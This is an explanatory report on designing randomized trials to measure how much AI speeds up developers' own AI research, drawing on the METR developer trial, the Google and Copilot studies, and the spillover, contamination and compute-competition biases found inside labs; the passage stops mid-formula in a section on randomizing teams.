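# How AI developers could run controlled experiments to measure AI speedup of their own research

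## What is AI speedup, and why run an experiment to measure it?

AI speedup is how much faster people work when they use AI systems. It matters especially to the companies that build those systems, because their researchers use the company's own models to write training code, monitor experiments and analyse results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was running AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour. That figure measures how long the agents ran, not how much faster the researchers worked. A developer can investigate the speedup with a controlled experiment, in which people do some of the work with the AI and some without it, chosen at random, and the developer compares the results.

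A developer would want to measure AI speedup for safety reasons, because AI that speeds up AI research helps build its own successor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that if each advance also makes the next one easier, decades of progress could happen within years. A trustworthy measurement could reveal this feedback loop early, which is why some developers' safety frameworks tie obligations to AI speedup.

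### Three meanings of speedup

Suppose a research engineer works 40 hours a week. Before AI, she spends half her time on code changes and half on written analyses of experiments. Each code change or analysis takes an hour, so she finishes 20 of each per week. Then she gets a coding agent that cuts the time for a code change to half an hour, but an analysis still takes an hour.

*Task speedup* is the time a task takes without the AI divided by the time it takes with the AI. Hers is 2x for code changes and 1x for analyses.

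*Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI raises her useful output across all her work. This is harder to determine. She could now do her old week's work in 30 hours, and 40/30 gives 1.33x, but she still works 40 hours. Suppose she still splits her time evenly. She now produces 20 analyses and 40 code changes, which would have taken 60 hours without AI, and 60/40 gives 1.5x. The lower figure leaves out what she gained by doing more of the work that AI sped up. The higher one values each of the 20 extra code changes at an hour of her time, though she had never thought them worth that long. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses the same arithmetic for an eight-hour day in a note on task substitution, and shows that under some simplifying assumptions the gain in value lies between the two figures. For example, if her output is worth the square root of (analyses × code changes),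 her uplift is 1.41x.

The gap between the bounds grows as AI improves. If AI speeds up coding by 5x instead of 2x, METR calculates speedups of 1.67x for the old mix of tasks, 3x for the new mix and 2.24x for value. This ordering assumes that people know where AI helps them and plan their time accordingly, and it can reverse if they don't.

*R&D acceleration* is the factor by which AI raises the developer's overall pace of AI progress. It depends on compute as well as labour, because the engineer's extra code changes lead to experiments that compete for the same chips as everyone else's. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives a rough formula in which the pace of research equals the speed of labour to the power 0.55, times experiment compute to the power 0.45. If the whole staff had the engineer's 1.41x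 speedup and compute stayed fixed, research would go 1.21x faster. The author also attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster staff do not enlarge, so R&D acceleration would be about 1.14x. The exponents are guesses. The author finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, which would put R&D acceleration between 1.07x and 1.18x.

So a tool that doubles coding speed might increase the company's pace by a seventh. Anthropic makes a similar point in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety document that accompanies the model). It expects that, with other factors constant, doubling the rate of progress would take far more than doubling per-person productivity.

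The same system card reported a 4x productivity gain, and Redwood Research objected that outsiders could not tell what the number meant. It could mean that AI was as valuable to the company as making every employee four times as fast at everything. It could also mean only that the tasks employees now choose would take them four times as long without AI, which is compatible with a far smaller gain to the company.

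### A convention for reporting

The ratio of times is the clearest form in which to report task speedup: 2x means half the time, 1x means no change, and anything below 1x means that the AI slowed people down. Published results often use percentages instead. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe a randomized trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks. They define the effect as a percentage change in completion time:

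S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

The corresponding speedup is 1 ÷ (1 + S). Their tasks took 19% longer with AI, so the speedup was 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84x. They acknowledge in a footnote that they use "speedup" loosely for a change in time, when it properly refers to a rate. The sign can also be confusing. In the first results of a follow-up trial, published in February, METR (2026) reported "a speedup of -18%", meaning that tasks took 18% less time. The speedup was therefore 1 ÷ 0.82, or 1.22x.

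| Result | Change in time | Task speedup | Confidence interval, as speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-2025 trial | +19% | 0.84x | 0.72x to 0.98x |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | 1.22x | 0.92x to 1.61x |
| Follow-up, new recruits | −4% | 1.04x | 0.92x to 1.18x |

Percentages also make large speedups look closer together than they are. An 80% cut in time is a 5x speedup, and a 90% cut is a 10x speedup.

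The measured speedup also depends on how it is averaged across tasks. Suppose AI cuts one task from ten hours to one and lengthens another from ten hours to twenty. The mean of the two speedups, 10x and 0.5x, is 5.25x, even though the tasks took 21 hours in total with AI and would have taken 20 without it. Dividing the average time without AI by the average time with AI gives 0.95x, which is the better measure if the goal is to find how much time AI saved.

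### The missing comparison

After an engineer fixes a bug with an AI agent's help, she can't repeat the task without the agent for a fair comparison, because she already knows where the bug is. The time she would have taken without AI is a *counterfactual*, something that would have happened under other conditions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines a treatment effect as the difference between the outcome for one unit (here, a task) with the treatment and the outcome for the same unit without it. Experimenters can observe only one of these outcomes, so they have to estimate the other from different tasks or people.

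A developer's ordinary records hold thousands of tasks done with and without AI, but comparing their times can give the wrong speedup because engineers choose which tasks to give the AI. Suppose an engineer has ten bugs to fix. Five are routine and would take two hours each by hand, and five are obscure and would take six. She gives the routine ones to an agent, but each still takes her two hours of prompting and checking, so the agent saves no time. In her records, assisted bugs take two hours and unassisted ones take six, which suggests a 3x speedup when the true figure is 1x. If she had instead given the agent only the obscure bugs, and it had again saved no time, the same comparison would have suggested that AI slowed her down.

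People do sort their tasks this way. In the follow-up trial, 30% to 50% of surveyed developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. This is a *selection effect*, a bias that arises when the tasks or people under study differ systematically from those left out. It can bias a trial as well as a log if participants choose which tasks to include in the trial.

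Comparing this year with last year has the same problem. OpenAI found that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 as use of its coding agent spread, but noted that its available compute had also grown significantly. At Anthropic, contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used that figure to estimate a researcher uplift of 2.83x, the square root of 8, assuming that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helps with nothing else. The result depends heavily on what a line of code is worth. If AI-written code needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, a figure Kwa calls sketchy, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold. With that adjustment, a version of the model where AI helps less with high-stakes code gives an uplift of between 1.84x and 2.08x.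 Kwa settles on about 2.5x, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

AI companies could also survey their staff. METR (2026) recommends surveys because they are cheap and easy to run, provided that the questions carefully define the quantity being estimated. But respondents have to imagine how fast they would have worked without AI, and the developers in the early-2025 trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

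### What random assignment does

In a randomized trial, chance decides which units get the AI. The *treatment* is the condition with the AI under test, and the *control* is the condition the experimenter compares it with. If a coin flip assigns each of the engineer's ten bugs to treatment or control, her preferences no longer affect which bugs get the AI. On average, both conditions get the same mix of routine and obscure bugs, and of everything else that affects the time, including things nobody recorded. Over many such trials, the estimates would centre on the true speedup, 1x.

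Even with random assignment, the groups in a single trial can differ by chance. In the trial by Becker and colleagues, the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by forecasts the developers made before the assignment. On raw averages, those tasks took 34% longer than the tasks without AI, but the difference was 19% after adjusting for forecast difficulty.

A trial estimates an *average effect*, the average difference that the treatment makes across the units. An average near 1x may hide large gains on some tasks and losses on others. The estimate comes with a *confidence interval*, a range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. At the usual 95% level, about 95 of 100 repeated trials would produce intervals that contain the true effect. The early-2025 interval, 0.72x to 0.98x, is entirely below 1x, which suggests a slowdown. The interval for the returning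 developers in the follow-up, 0.92x to 1.61x, is compatible with a mild slowdown, no effect or a large gain.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template for stating such results, and the early-2025 trial fits it well. Between February and June 2025, allowing experienced developers to use AI tools on open-source projects they knew increased their completion time by 19% (interval 2% to 39%), compared with banning generative AI. Claims about other people, tasks or models need further evidence.

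### Human uplift studies and their difficulties

These trials are a type of human uplift study, which measures how access to AI changes people's performance on a task. Many such studies test for dangerous capabilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, describes a common design in which one group has AI tools and the other has only basic internet access. When a developer measures speedup of its own research, the participants are its staff and the main outcome is how long their work takes.

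*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what goes wrong in such studies. It draws on interviews with 16 people who had run them, covering 16 studies, 15 of them randomized, with a median of 110 participants. Paskov, Wei and colleagues call the studies' name a misnomer, since some show no improvement. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the paper contains little about trials inside a developer.

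Paskov and colleagues group the practitioners' complaints into nine difficulties. Test tasks capture only part of the real work, and a fair control condition is hard to define when AI is built into everyday tools. Suitable participants are scarce or expensive, and their skill with AI varies and keeps changing. The provider may alter the model during a study without notice. People in the control group can end up using the AI, and participants know whether they have been given it, so their expectations may affect how they perform. Secrecy limits what researchers publish afterwards, and it is unclear how far a result applies to the next model.

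An AI developer avoids some of these problems because it employs the people it wants to study and can freeze the model version for the length of a trial. Leakage of the treatment into the control group is probably worse, though. One interviewee contrasted this with drug trials, where control patients usually cannot get the drug. An engineer in the control group may have the AI open in another window. Even if she follows the rules, she may copy a method that a colleague learned from the AI. This is *spillover*, an effect of one unit's treatment on another unit's results, and it can happen in many ways when engineers share a codebase.

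The remedies conflict. Short, closely supervised tasks keep the two conditions separate but resemble real research less. Projects that run for weeks are more realistic, but they leave more time for the treatment to leak into the control group and for the model to change. Paskov and colleagues conclude that no single study can settle a question of safety, and they want policy decisions to rest on several studies with complementary designs.

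## How does randomizing single tasks work?

A single task is the smallest unit that a company can sensibly randomize. Engineers list work they were going to do anyway, and each task is randomly assigned to be done with AI allowed or not allowed. Becker and colleagues used this design in the early-2025 trial. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, counts that trial as the first independent randomized one in the literature it covers. AI tools have changed so much since then that the 19% slowdown is out of date, but a company could still copy most of the method.

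### The procedure

The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to), such as the Haskell compiler and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. On average, they had five years' experience of their project and had made 1,500 commits, or saved changes, to it. Becker and colleagues paid them $150 an hour and trained them briefly on Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. The developers then followed these steps:

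1. List real issues from the project, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split long ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible.
2. Forecast how long each issue would take with AI and how long it would take without.
3. Send in the list. For each issue, the experimenters flipped a simulated coin to allow or forbid AI.
4. Work on the issues in any order while recording the screen. If the coin allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool, or none. If it didn't, they had to do without generative AI, including autocomplete that runs on a language model, but they could still use search engines.
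5. Submit the code to the project's usual review, make any changes the reviewer wants, and report the minutes of active work before and after review.

The developers committed to their lists before the coin flip, so AI could not change what counted as a task. Some earlier studies instead counted lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a project). AI can raise those counts without any more work getting done, for example if developers split one change into two. The developers also forecast how long each task would take before the coin flip. Otherwise, a developer who knew she had to fix a bug by hand might have forecast a longer time.

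The treatment was permission to use AI, and developers didn't always use it. They didn't prompt a model in 16.4% of the AI-allowed recordings that the experimenters labelled in detail. A company that wants to know what its staff gain from having a model should also let them choose when to use it, because they make that choice in their normal work.

How developers are paid can distort how long they take on tasks. Becker and colleagues decided against a bonus for each completed issue, which could have tempted developers to split issues further or lower their standards. But a reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's post *On METR's AI Coding RCT* (2025) objected that hourly pay gives people little reason to hurry, so they might sit idle while the AI works. This would bias the estimate only if people dawdled more in one condition than the other. The recordings showed a somewhat higher share of idle time when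 developers could use AI.

The recordings also let the experimenters check whether developers followed the rules. Developers used AI in 3 of the 54 labelled recordings of tasks where it was not allowed, at least once apparently by accident. The experimenters removed another developer from the trial for widespread cheating. They also compared the length of the recordings with the times developers reported. On the same set of tasks, the slowdown was 25% by recording length and 24% by self-report.

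### Turning times into a speedup

Suppose a research engineer runs this procedure on six tasks of her own, with these invented results:

| Task | AI | Forecast without AI | Actual time | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Forbidden | 30 min | 40 min | 1.33 |
| B | Forbidden | 60 min | 60 min | 1.00 |
| C | Forbidden | 120 min | 90 min | 0.75 |
| D | Allowed | 60 min | 36 min | 0.60 |
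| E | Allowed | 120 min | 96 min | 0.80 |
| F | Allowed | 240 min | 256 min | 1.07 |

The coin flips happened to assign AI to her longer tasks. She had forecast an average of 140 minutes for those tasks and 70 for the others. The tasks took 129 minutes on average with AI and 63 without it, so comparing only these averages would make AI seem to have doubled her time. But tasks with AI typically took 0.8 times as long as she had forecast, while tasks without it took as long as she had forecast. AI therefore seems to have cut her time by 20%, a 1.25x speedup.

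Becker and colleagues made this kind of adjustment with a regression, a formula fitted to all the tasks at once:

log T = α + β × A + δ × log F + ε

T is the time the task took, F is the forecast without AI, and A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. The error term ε is what the other terms don't explain. Fitting the formula means choosing the α, β and δ that minimize the sum of the squared errors. The change in time is S = e^β − 1, and the task speedup is 1 ÷ e^β. For the six invented tasks, α is 0, δ is 1 and β is −0.223. Since e^−0.223 is 0.8, the regression also gives a 1.25x speedup.

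The formula uses logarithms because AI is more likely to change task times by a similar percentage than by a similar number of minutes. A 20% saving is 6 minutes on a half-hour task and 48 minutes on a four-hour task, but on the log scale both are a drop of 0.223. Logs also keep the result from being dominated by a few long tasks like Task F, which accounts for two-thirds of the engineer's time with AI.

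The forecasts serve as a proxy for task difficulty, and they don't have to be accurate. If the engineer always guesses 20% too low, α absorbs the error, and if she underestimates long tasks more than short ones, δ absorbs it. In the trial, the correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it, so the forecasts accounted for 35% to 41% of the variation in times. Removing that much variation would make a confidence interval about a fifth narrower.

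Reading e^β as a ratio of average times requires the errors to be equally spread out in both conditions. But AI might make times less predictable, saving an hour on one task and wasting an afternoon on the next. If the errors follow a bell curve on the log scale, with a standard deviation of 0.8 with AI and 0.6 without, the ratio of average times is 15% higher than e^β. A company should therefore also report the plain ratio of averages, as Becker and colleagues did.

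Six tasks are far too few in any case. The 95% interval for the invented example runs from 0.45x to 3.4x.

### The gap between felt and measured speedup

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The regression gave a β of about 0.17, which corresponds to the 19% increase in time. About three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI. Nobody had expected this, including the 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts who read a description of the trial and predicted its outcome.

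| Estimate | Change in time | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts, beforehand | −39% | 1.64x |
| Machine-learning experts, beforehand | −38% | 1.61x |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% | 1.32x |
| Developers, after the trial | −20% | 1.25x |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84x |

The developers barely changed their minds. They had recorded how long each task took, so their mistake was in judging how long the tasks would have taken without AI. In the interview *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, Becker told McKenzie he thought the experiment was too small to show that people systematically overestimate their speedup, but large enough to show that self-reports are unreliable. He warned against putting much faith in surveys that ask AI researchers how much AI speeds up their work.

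The developers' forecasts were still informative about which tasks suited AI. The slowdown was smaller on tasks where they forecast larger gains, and there was no slowdown in the third of tasks with the highest forecast gains. So engineers may be able to rank tasks by how much AI helps, even if they get the overall size of the effect wrong.

Most of the work took place in February and March 2025, mainly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but selection effects in the follow-up trial made the size of the change unclear.

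### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown:

- **Too much optimism about AI.** Developers could always have worked without it, so AI should not have slowed them down if they had known when it was costing them time.
- **Familiarity with the code.** The slowdown was greater on types of task that developers said they knew well.
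- **Large, complex projects.** The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and developers reported that the AI sometimes made stray edits in unrelated places.
- **Unreliable output.** Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then reverted everything and did it by hand.
- **Unwritten knowledge.** A developer might know that an odd-looking line must stay for compatibility with older versions, but the model doesn't.

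The recordings show that when AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it.

The experimenters found evidence against six other explanations for the slowdown, including some that would have undermined the trial. Developers who used comparable editors in both conditions still had a 24% slowdown, which suggests they weren't slow just because Cursor was not their usual editor. The slowdown was 21% among developers who didn't accidentally leave any assigned task unfinished, so it doesn't seem to have come from people abandoning hard tasks when they couldn't use AI. The experimenters also had to fill in missing review times for about 12% of tasks. When they assumed an extra hour of review for the missing tasks in one condition and none in the other, the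 slowdown was 14% or 23%, depending on which condition got the hour.

The evidence was mixed or absent for the remaining ten possible explanations. One was that developers did more than the issue required when they had AI. They did write more code with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. These analyses split 246 tasks into small groups, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any single analysis. The analyses are better at showing that no single flaw easily explains away the result than at showing what caused it.

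### Each person as their own control

Randomizing tasks makes the experiment a within-subject trial, in which each engineer works both with and without AI, so her general speed affects both sides of the comparison. If a company instead gave AI to half its engineers and compared them with the rest, a few exceptionally fast people in one half could distort the result. The forecasts also help account for differences in speed, because a fast engineer forecasts short times for herself. Becker and colleagues found that once they had accounted for the forecasts, knowing who did a task explained little more about how long it took.

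Flipping a coin for each task does not guarantee that each person does a similar number of tasks with and without AI. One developer completed 12 tasks with AI and only 5 without. Becker and colleagues tried a more balanced scheme on 25 early tasks but dropped it because the developers' task lists were too short. A company with a long backlog could have each engineer pair tasks of similar forecast length and flip a coin to decide which task in each pair is done with AI.

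The developers in the early-2025 trial also did real work that their projects needed, and other maintainers usually reviewed it. In an earlier trial by Peng and colleagues (2023), developers instead wrote a basic web server in JavaScript, and those with AI finished 56% faster. That task needs no knowledge of an existing codebase, and models have probably seen many similar programs in training. However, the early-2025 sample leaned towards short tasks and left out reviewing other people's code and discussing designs.

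### When one task affects another

The weakness of the design is that one person's tasks are not independent. This was the computer scientist Ben Recht's main criticism in *Are developers finally out of a job* (2025). A clean comparison requires each task's time to depend only on whether that task got AI, not on which other tasks did. But the developers chose the order of their tasks, and order affects speed because people get better with a new tool as they practise and tire over a long run of tasks. Recht concluded that the trial could not measure the speedup precisely and that its error bars meant little.

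If developers did the tasks without AI first, while they were fresh, and left the AI tasks for the evening, AI would look slower than it is. Nate Rush, who led the trial with Becker, replied on Hacker News (as narush) that this was a valid concern. The team had no evidence either way on whether it had happened. The trial's recruitment notice had promised to randomize the order of tasks to some extent, but the team dropped this before work began. A company could easily draw the order at random along with the condition, at least within each week's list.

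Random order would not remove spillover. Suppose a task takes an engineer two hours by hand and one hour with AI, a 2x speedup. On Monday she uses AI to write a testing script, and on Tuesday she reuses it in a task without AI, which takes 90 minutes instead of two hours. If this happens on every task without AI, the measured speedup is only 1.5x. The company could reduce the problem by choosing tasks from unrelated parts of the code, but some of what she learned on Monday will still help her on Tuesday.

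Recht also complained that the regression assumes the same speedup for everyone, but this matters less. If the tasks don't affect one another, random assignment makes β an estimate of the average effect on log time even when AI helps some people and hinders others. He would have preferred only the average time in each condition, with its standard deviation. But the raw averages would have made AI look worse, because they don't adjust for the chance difference in task difficulty.

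### How far the result carries

Sixteen developers is a small sample, and people who depend heavily on AI may have been less willing to take part. The number of developers matters as well as the number of tasks, because one person's times all reflect the same skills and habits. Becker and colleagues tried several ways of calculating the interval. Allowing for similarities among each developer's tasks made little difference, but repeatedly redrawing both developers and tasks from the data gave a somewhat wider interval. The original interval starts at 2%, so it would not have to widen much to include no effect.

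They defend the narrower interval because they assigned AI by task and did not draw the developers at random from a larger population. The interval therefore describes the effect on these 16 people. This is reasonable, but a company that tests 16 engineers to learn about a thousand would need the wider interval and would have to choose the engineers at random.

Many critics thought the developers lacked practice with the tools, but the trial data give this explanation little support. Only 44% had used Cursor before, and Mowshowitz considered this by far the strongest argument against the result. He wanted a replication with people who had worked full time with such tools for at least a few weeks. However, developers with earlier Cursor experience had a similar slowdown to the rest, and developers showed no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. narush added that earlier studies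 had found speedups among people with similar or less experience of their tools.

Longer practice might still matter. The one developer with more than 50 hours on Cursor appeared to be faster with AI, by roughly 25%. After publication, a second developer told the team that he had used it for over 100 hours before the trial, and he had been slower with AI. With both included, the effect was about zero, but two people are too few to settle the question. Very long experience also makes the comparison harder to interpret, as narush pointed out, because people who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. That would raise the measured speedup even if the AI had not improved.

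For an AI company, the largest difference from the trial is that its staff do AI research rather than maintain open-source software. Becker told McKenzie that the trial's setting was "extremely weird", and that what made it weird also drove the results. Becker and colleagues say that their findings are compatible with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Two differences would favour AI at an AI company. Its codebase may be as large as those in the trial, but a new hire won't know it as well as a maintainer knows a project after five years, and a script for a single experiment may not have to meet the standards of a public library.

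Two of the projects were close to AI research. GPT-NeoX is a library for training language models, and Hugging Face's transformers is a library for running and training them. Together they supplied 12 of the 246 tasks, too few for a separate estimate. A company would have to draw tasks from its own backlog to find out how much AI speeds up its research.

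## When should people or teams be randomized instead?

A company can avoid most of the spillover between an engineer's own tasks by randomizing people instead of tasks, so that each engineer works under one condition for the whole trial. This also captures gains that no single task would reveal, such as when AI lets an engineer drop a slow line of work and start a more useful one. It therefore comes closer to measuring researcher uplift.

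Randomizing people makes the estimate less precise, because differences in speed between engineers no longer cancel out. The two groups also still work together. If they affect each other a lot, the company may have to randomize whole teams, which reduces precision further.

### Google's trial of 96 engineers

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 96 Google software engineers attempted the same task, half with AI and half without. All 96 first learned to use three AI features of Google's code editor: autocompletion, a paste command that adapts code to its new surroundings, and a box for requesting changes in plain English. The researchers assigned the conditions only after this training, so the groups could not differ in how they were trained.

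The task was to build a service that logged messages from a fictional product. The engineers started from ten files containing 474 lines of code and finished when all the tests passed. The researchers took the times from the activity logs of the editor and related tools, not from the engineers' own reports.

Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average and those without took 114, a ratio of 1.19x. The researchers' best estimate is that AI reduced time by 21%, a speedup of 1.27x, based on a regression on log time that adjusts for seniority, daily coding hours and earlier use of AI tools. The 95% interval runs from 0.97x to 1.67x, so it just includes no effect.

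The adjustment mattered because chance had put more heavy coders in the AI group. In that group, 44% of engineers coded for at least five hours a day, compared with 28% in the control group, and these heavy coders were about 32% faster with or without AI. A regression that left out these differences between engineers estimated the time saved at 26%. A company could prevent this kind of imbalance by first grouping similar people together and then randomizing within each group.

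The interval is wide because people differ so much and each engineer contributed only one measurement. Time on the task ranged from 4 minutes to 4.5 hours, and three participants never finished. Google would have needed about four times as many engineers to halve the interval's width. The 21% estimate is out of date because the tools are from the summer of 2024, but a company that randomizes people today would face the same variation.

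### Trials in ordinary work at three companies

Companies can also randomize access to a tool and let people carry on with their normal jobs. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three such trials of GitHub Copilot, which was then an autocompletion tool. The outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week.

| Company | Developers | What chance assigned | Trial period | Change among adopters | 95% interval |
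|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | 616 individuals, and 1,130 people in teams | Sept 2022 to Apr 2023 | +27% | 2% to 53% |
| Accenture | 320 | Individuals | Jul to Dec 2023 | +18% | −19% to 55% |
| Electronics manufacturer (unnamed) | 3,054 | Start dates for teams | Sept to Oct 2023 | +54% | −30% to 138% |
| Combined | 4,867 after exclusions | | | +26% | 6% to 46% |

The intervals are this wide, even with thousands of developers, partly because weekly output is erratic and partly because many people ignored the tool. At Microsoft, developers completed no pull requests in 63% of the weeks in the data. Only 8.5% of the treatment group there signed up in the first two weeks, and the share reached 42.5% only after two reminder emails the following February.

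Low adoption dilutes the effect. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, offering Copilot raised pull requests by 3.9% across the whole treatment group. If all of the gain came from the developers who adopted it, their pull requests rose by 22%. But the standard error grows in the same proportion, from 3.8 to 22 percentage points. To limit this problem, Cui and colleagues gave more weight in their main estimates to the weeks when adoption differed most between the two groups.

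At an AI company, the difficulty would instead be getting the control group to stop using AI, because researchers there already depend on it. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. Even in 2023, Microsoft ended its trial early because developers in the control group were asking for Copilot.

Long trials also run into events unrelated to AI. Accenture abandoned an earlier Copilot trial after layoffs that included 42% of the participants. Data from the remaining developers gave an estimated 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Cui and colleagues leave this trial out of their main result because Microsoft did not keep all the usage data. Including it would lower the combined estimate from 26% to 21%. Leaving it out is defensible, but none of the trials had a public analysis plan written in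 advance. A company that wants outsiders to trust its result should decide beforehand how it will handle an interrupted trial.

### What frontier developers have published

As of early December 2026, no frontier AI developer appears to have published a randomized trial of AI speedup on its own research staff. Google and Microsoft have run trials, but these covered software developers in general. Labs may have run such trials on their research staff privately. Three of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners were unlikely ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons.

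Most public evidence from inside labs does not come from randomized experiments. OpenAI's September figures track activity over time. In a survey by Anthropic, employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. Anthropic has also run a randomized trial with software developers, but mainly to study learning. According to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*, the 52 participants worked with an unfamiliar Python library. Those with AI finished only marginally faster and averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those without.

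Outside assessors have had more access, but they haven't reported a trial on lab staff either. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's performance data, computing resources, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

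The closest published example for a lab to copy is probably a pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). The pilot randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to make the same script for fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data) run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8x speedup over the older model.

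### Spillover inside a lab

A lab wants to compare how its research goes when everyone has the AI with how it goes when nobody does. A trial that gives AI to half the staff instead compares two groups inside one lab, and people doing real research interact more than participants who each do a fixed task alone. The measured effect will be too small if the engineers with AI help the control group, and too large if they get in its way.

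**Shared code and tools** usually make the measured speedup too small. Suppose a task takes 10 hours in a lab without AI. Engineers in the treatment group use AI to write a better testing tool, which cuts everyone's time by a tenth, and AI also halves the treatment group's remaining time. The control group now takes 9 hours and the treatment group 4.5, so the measured speedup is 2x, while the speedup over the original 10 hours is 2.2x. The measured speedup is instead too large if the AI-written code is bad and engineers in the control group lose days to fixing it.

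**Review queues** tend to inflate the measured speedup. Suppose a code change takes 8 hours to write by hand and 4 with AI, then waits for a reviewer. The wait is 2 hours if nobody has AI, 3 if half the staff do and 4 if everyone does, because more code arrives. In a trial that gives half the staff AI, writing and waiting take 11 hours without AI and 7 with it, a speedup of 1.57x. But giving everyone AI would only cut the total from 10 hours to 8, a speedup of 1.25x. The bias would be smaller if reviewers in the AI group used AI to clear the queue faster, since that would shorten the control group's waits too.

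**Help from treated colleagues** can bias the measured effect in either direction. An engineer with AI may have more time to answer a colleague's question, or may ask the AI and pass on the answer. Either would speed up the control group and make the measured effect too small. But human help can also disappear. At OpenAI, researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding its troubleshooting sessions. Without AI or those sessions, an engineer may be slower than she was before AI arrived, which would make the measured effect too large.

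**Competition for compute** makes the measured effect too large. Suppose two teams share enough chips for 100 experiments a week, and each runs 50. AI then lets one team prepare twice as many. If the scheduler divides the chips in proportion to requests, that team runs 67 experiments and the other runs 33, so AI appears to have doubled output. If both teams had AI, each would run 50 again. Any real gain would have to come from choosing or designing better experiments.

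Chips move quickly to whoever can use them. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59%. The allocation to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of that drop.

A lab could prevent this competition by giving each person or team a fixed quota of compute for the trial. The result would then hold only for that amount of compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for its researchers when they become more productive. A trial with quotas excludes the effect of those purchases, so it is suitable for isolating the effect of AI on labour but not for forecasting the company's pace of research.

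Some of these biases raise the measured speedup and others lower it, so a lab can't assume that its measurement is a lower bound. It should record review times, support requests and compute use in both groups, so that it can at least tell which sources of bias were present.

### When the control group uses the AI

Paskov and colleagues distinguish spillover from *contamination*, in which people in the control group use the forbidden AI themselves. Contamination makes the measured effect too small if the AI helps. The practitioners they interviewed suggested monitoring use, blocking sites on the network, handing out restricted laptops and having the groups work at different times. They also suggested an amnesty at the end, when participants could admit to breaking the rules without penalty. A lab can prevent contamination more easily because it runs the model and can switch off access for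 particular accounts.

Some practitioners also remove people who break the rules. This is risky because the engineers who cheat may gain the most from AI, and removing them from only one group makes the groups less comparable. It is safer to keep everyone in their assigned group and report how many broke the rules. The lab can then correct for contamination as Cui and colleagues corrected for low adoption. If everyone in the treatment group and a fifth of the control group use the AI, the groups differ in use by only 80 percentage points. Dividing the difference in average output by 0.8 estimates AI's effect on the output of people whose use of it depended on their assignment.

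### Randomizing whole teams

If teammates mostly share code, reviews and advice with each other, a lab can keep much of the spillover inside each team by assigning the whole team to one condition. The best groups may not match the organisation chart. For example, two teams that constantly review each other's code should probably be randomized as one.

However, people on the same team have similar results because they share a manager, a codebase and deadlines, so eight teammates provide less information than eight engineers from different teams. Donner, Birkett and Buck (1981), in *Randomization by Cluster*, give the standard correction to the sample size, known as the *design effect*:

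design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

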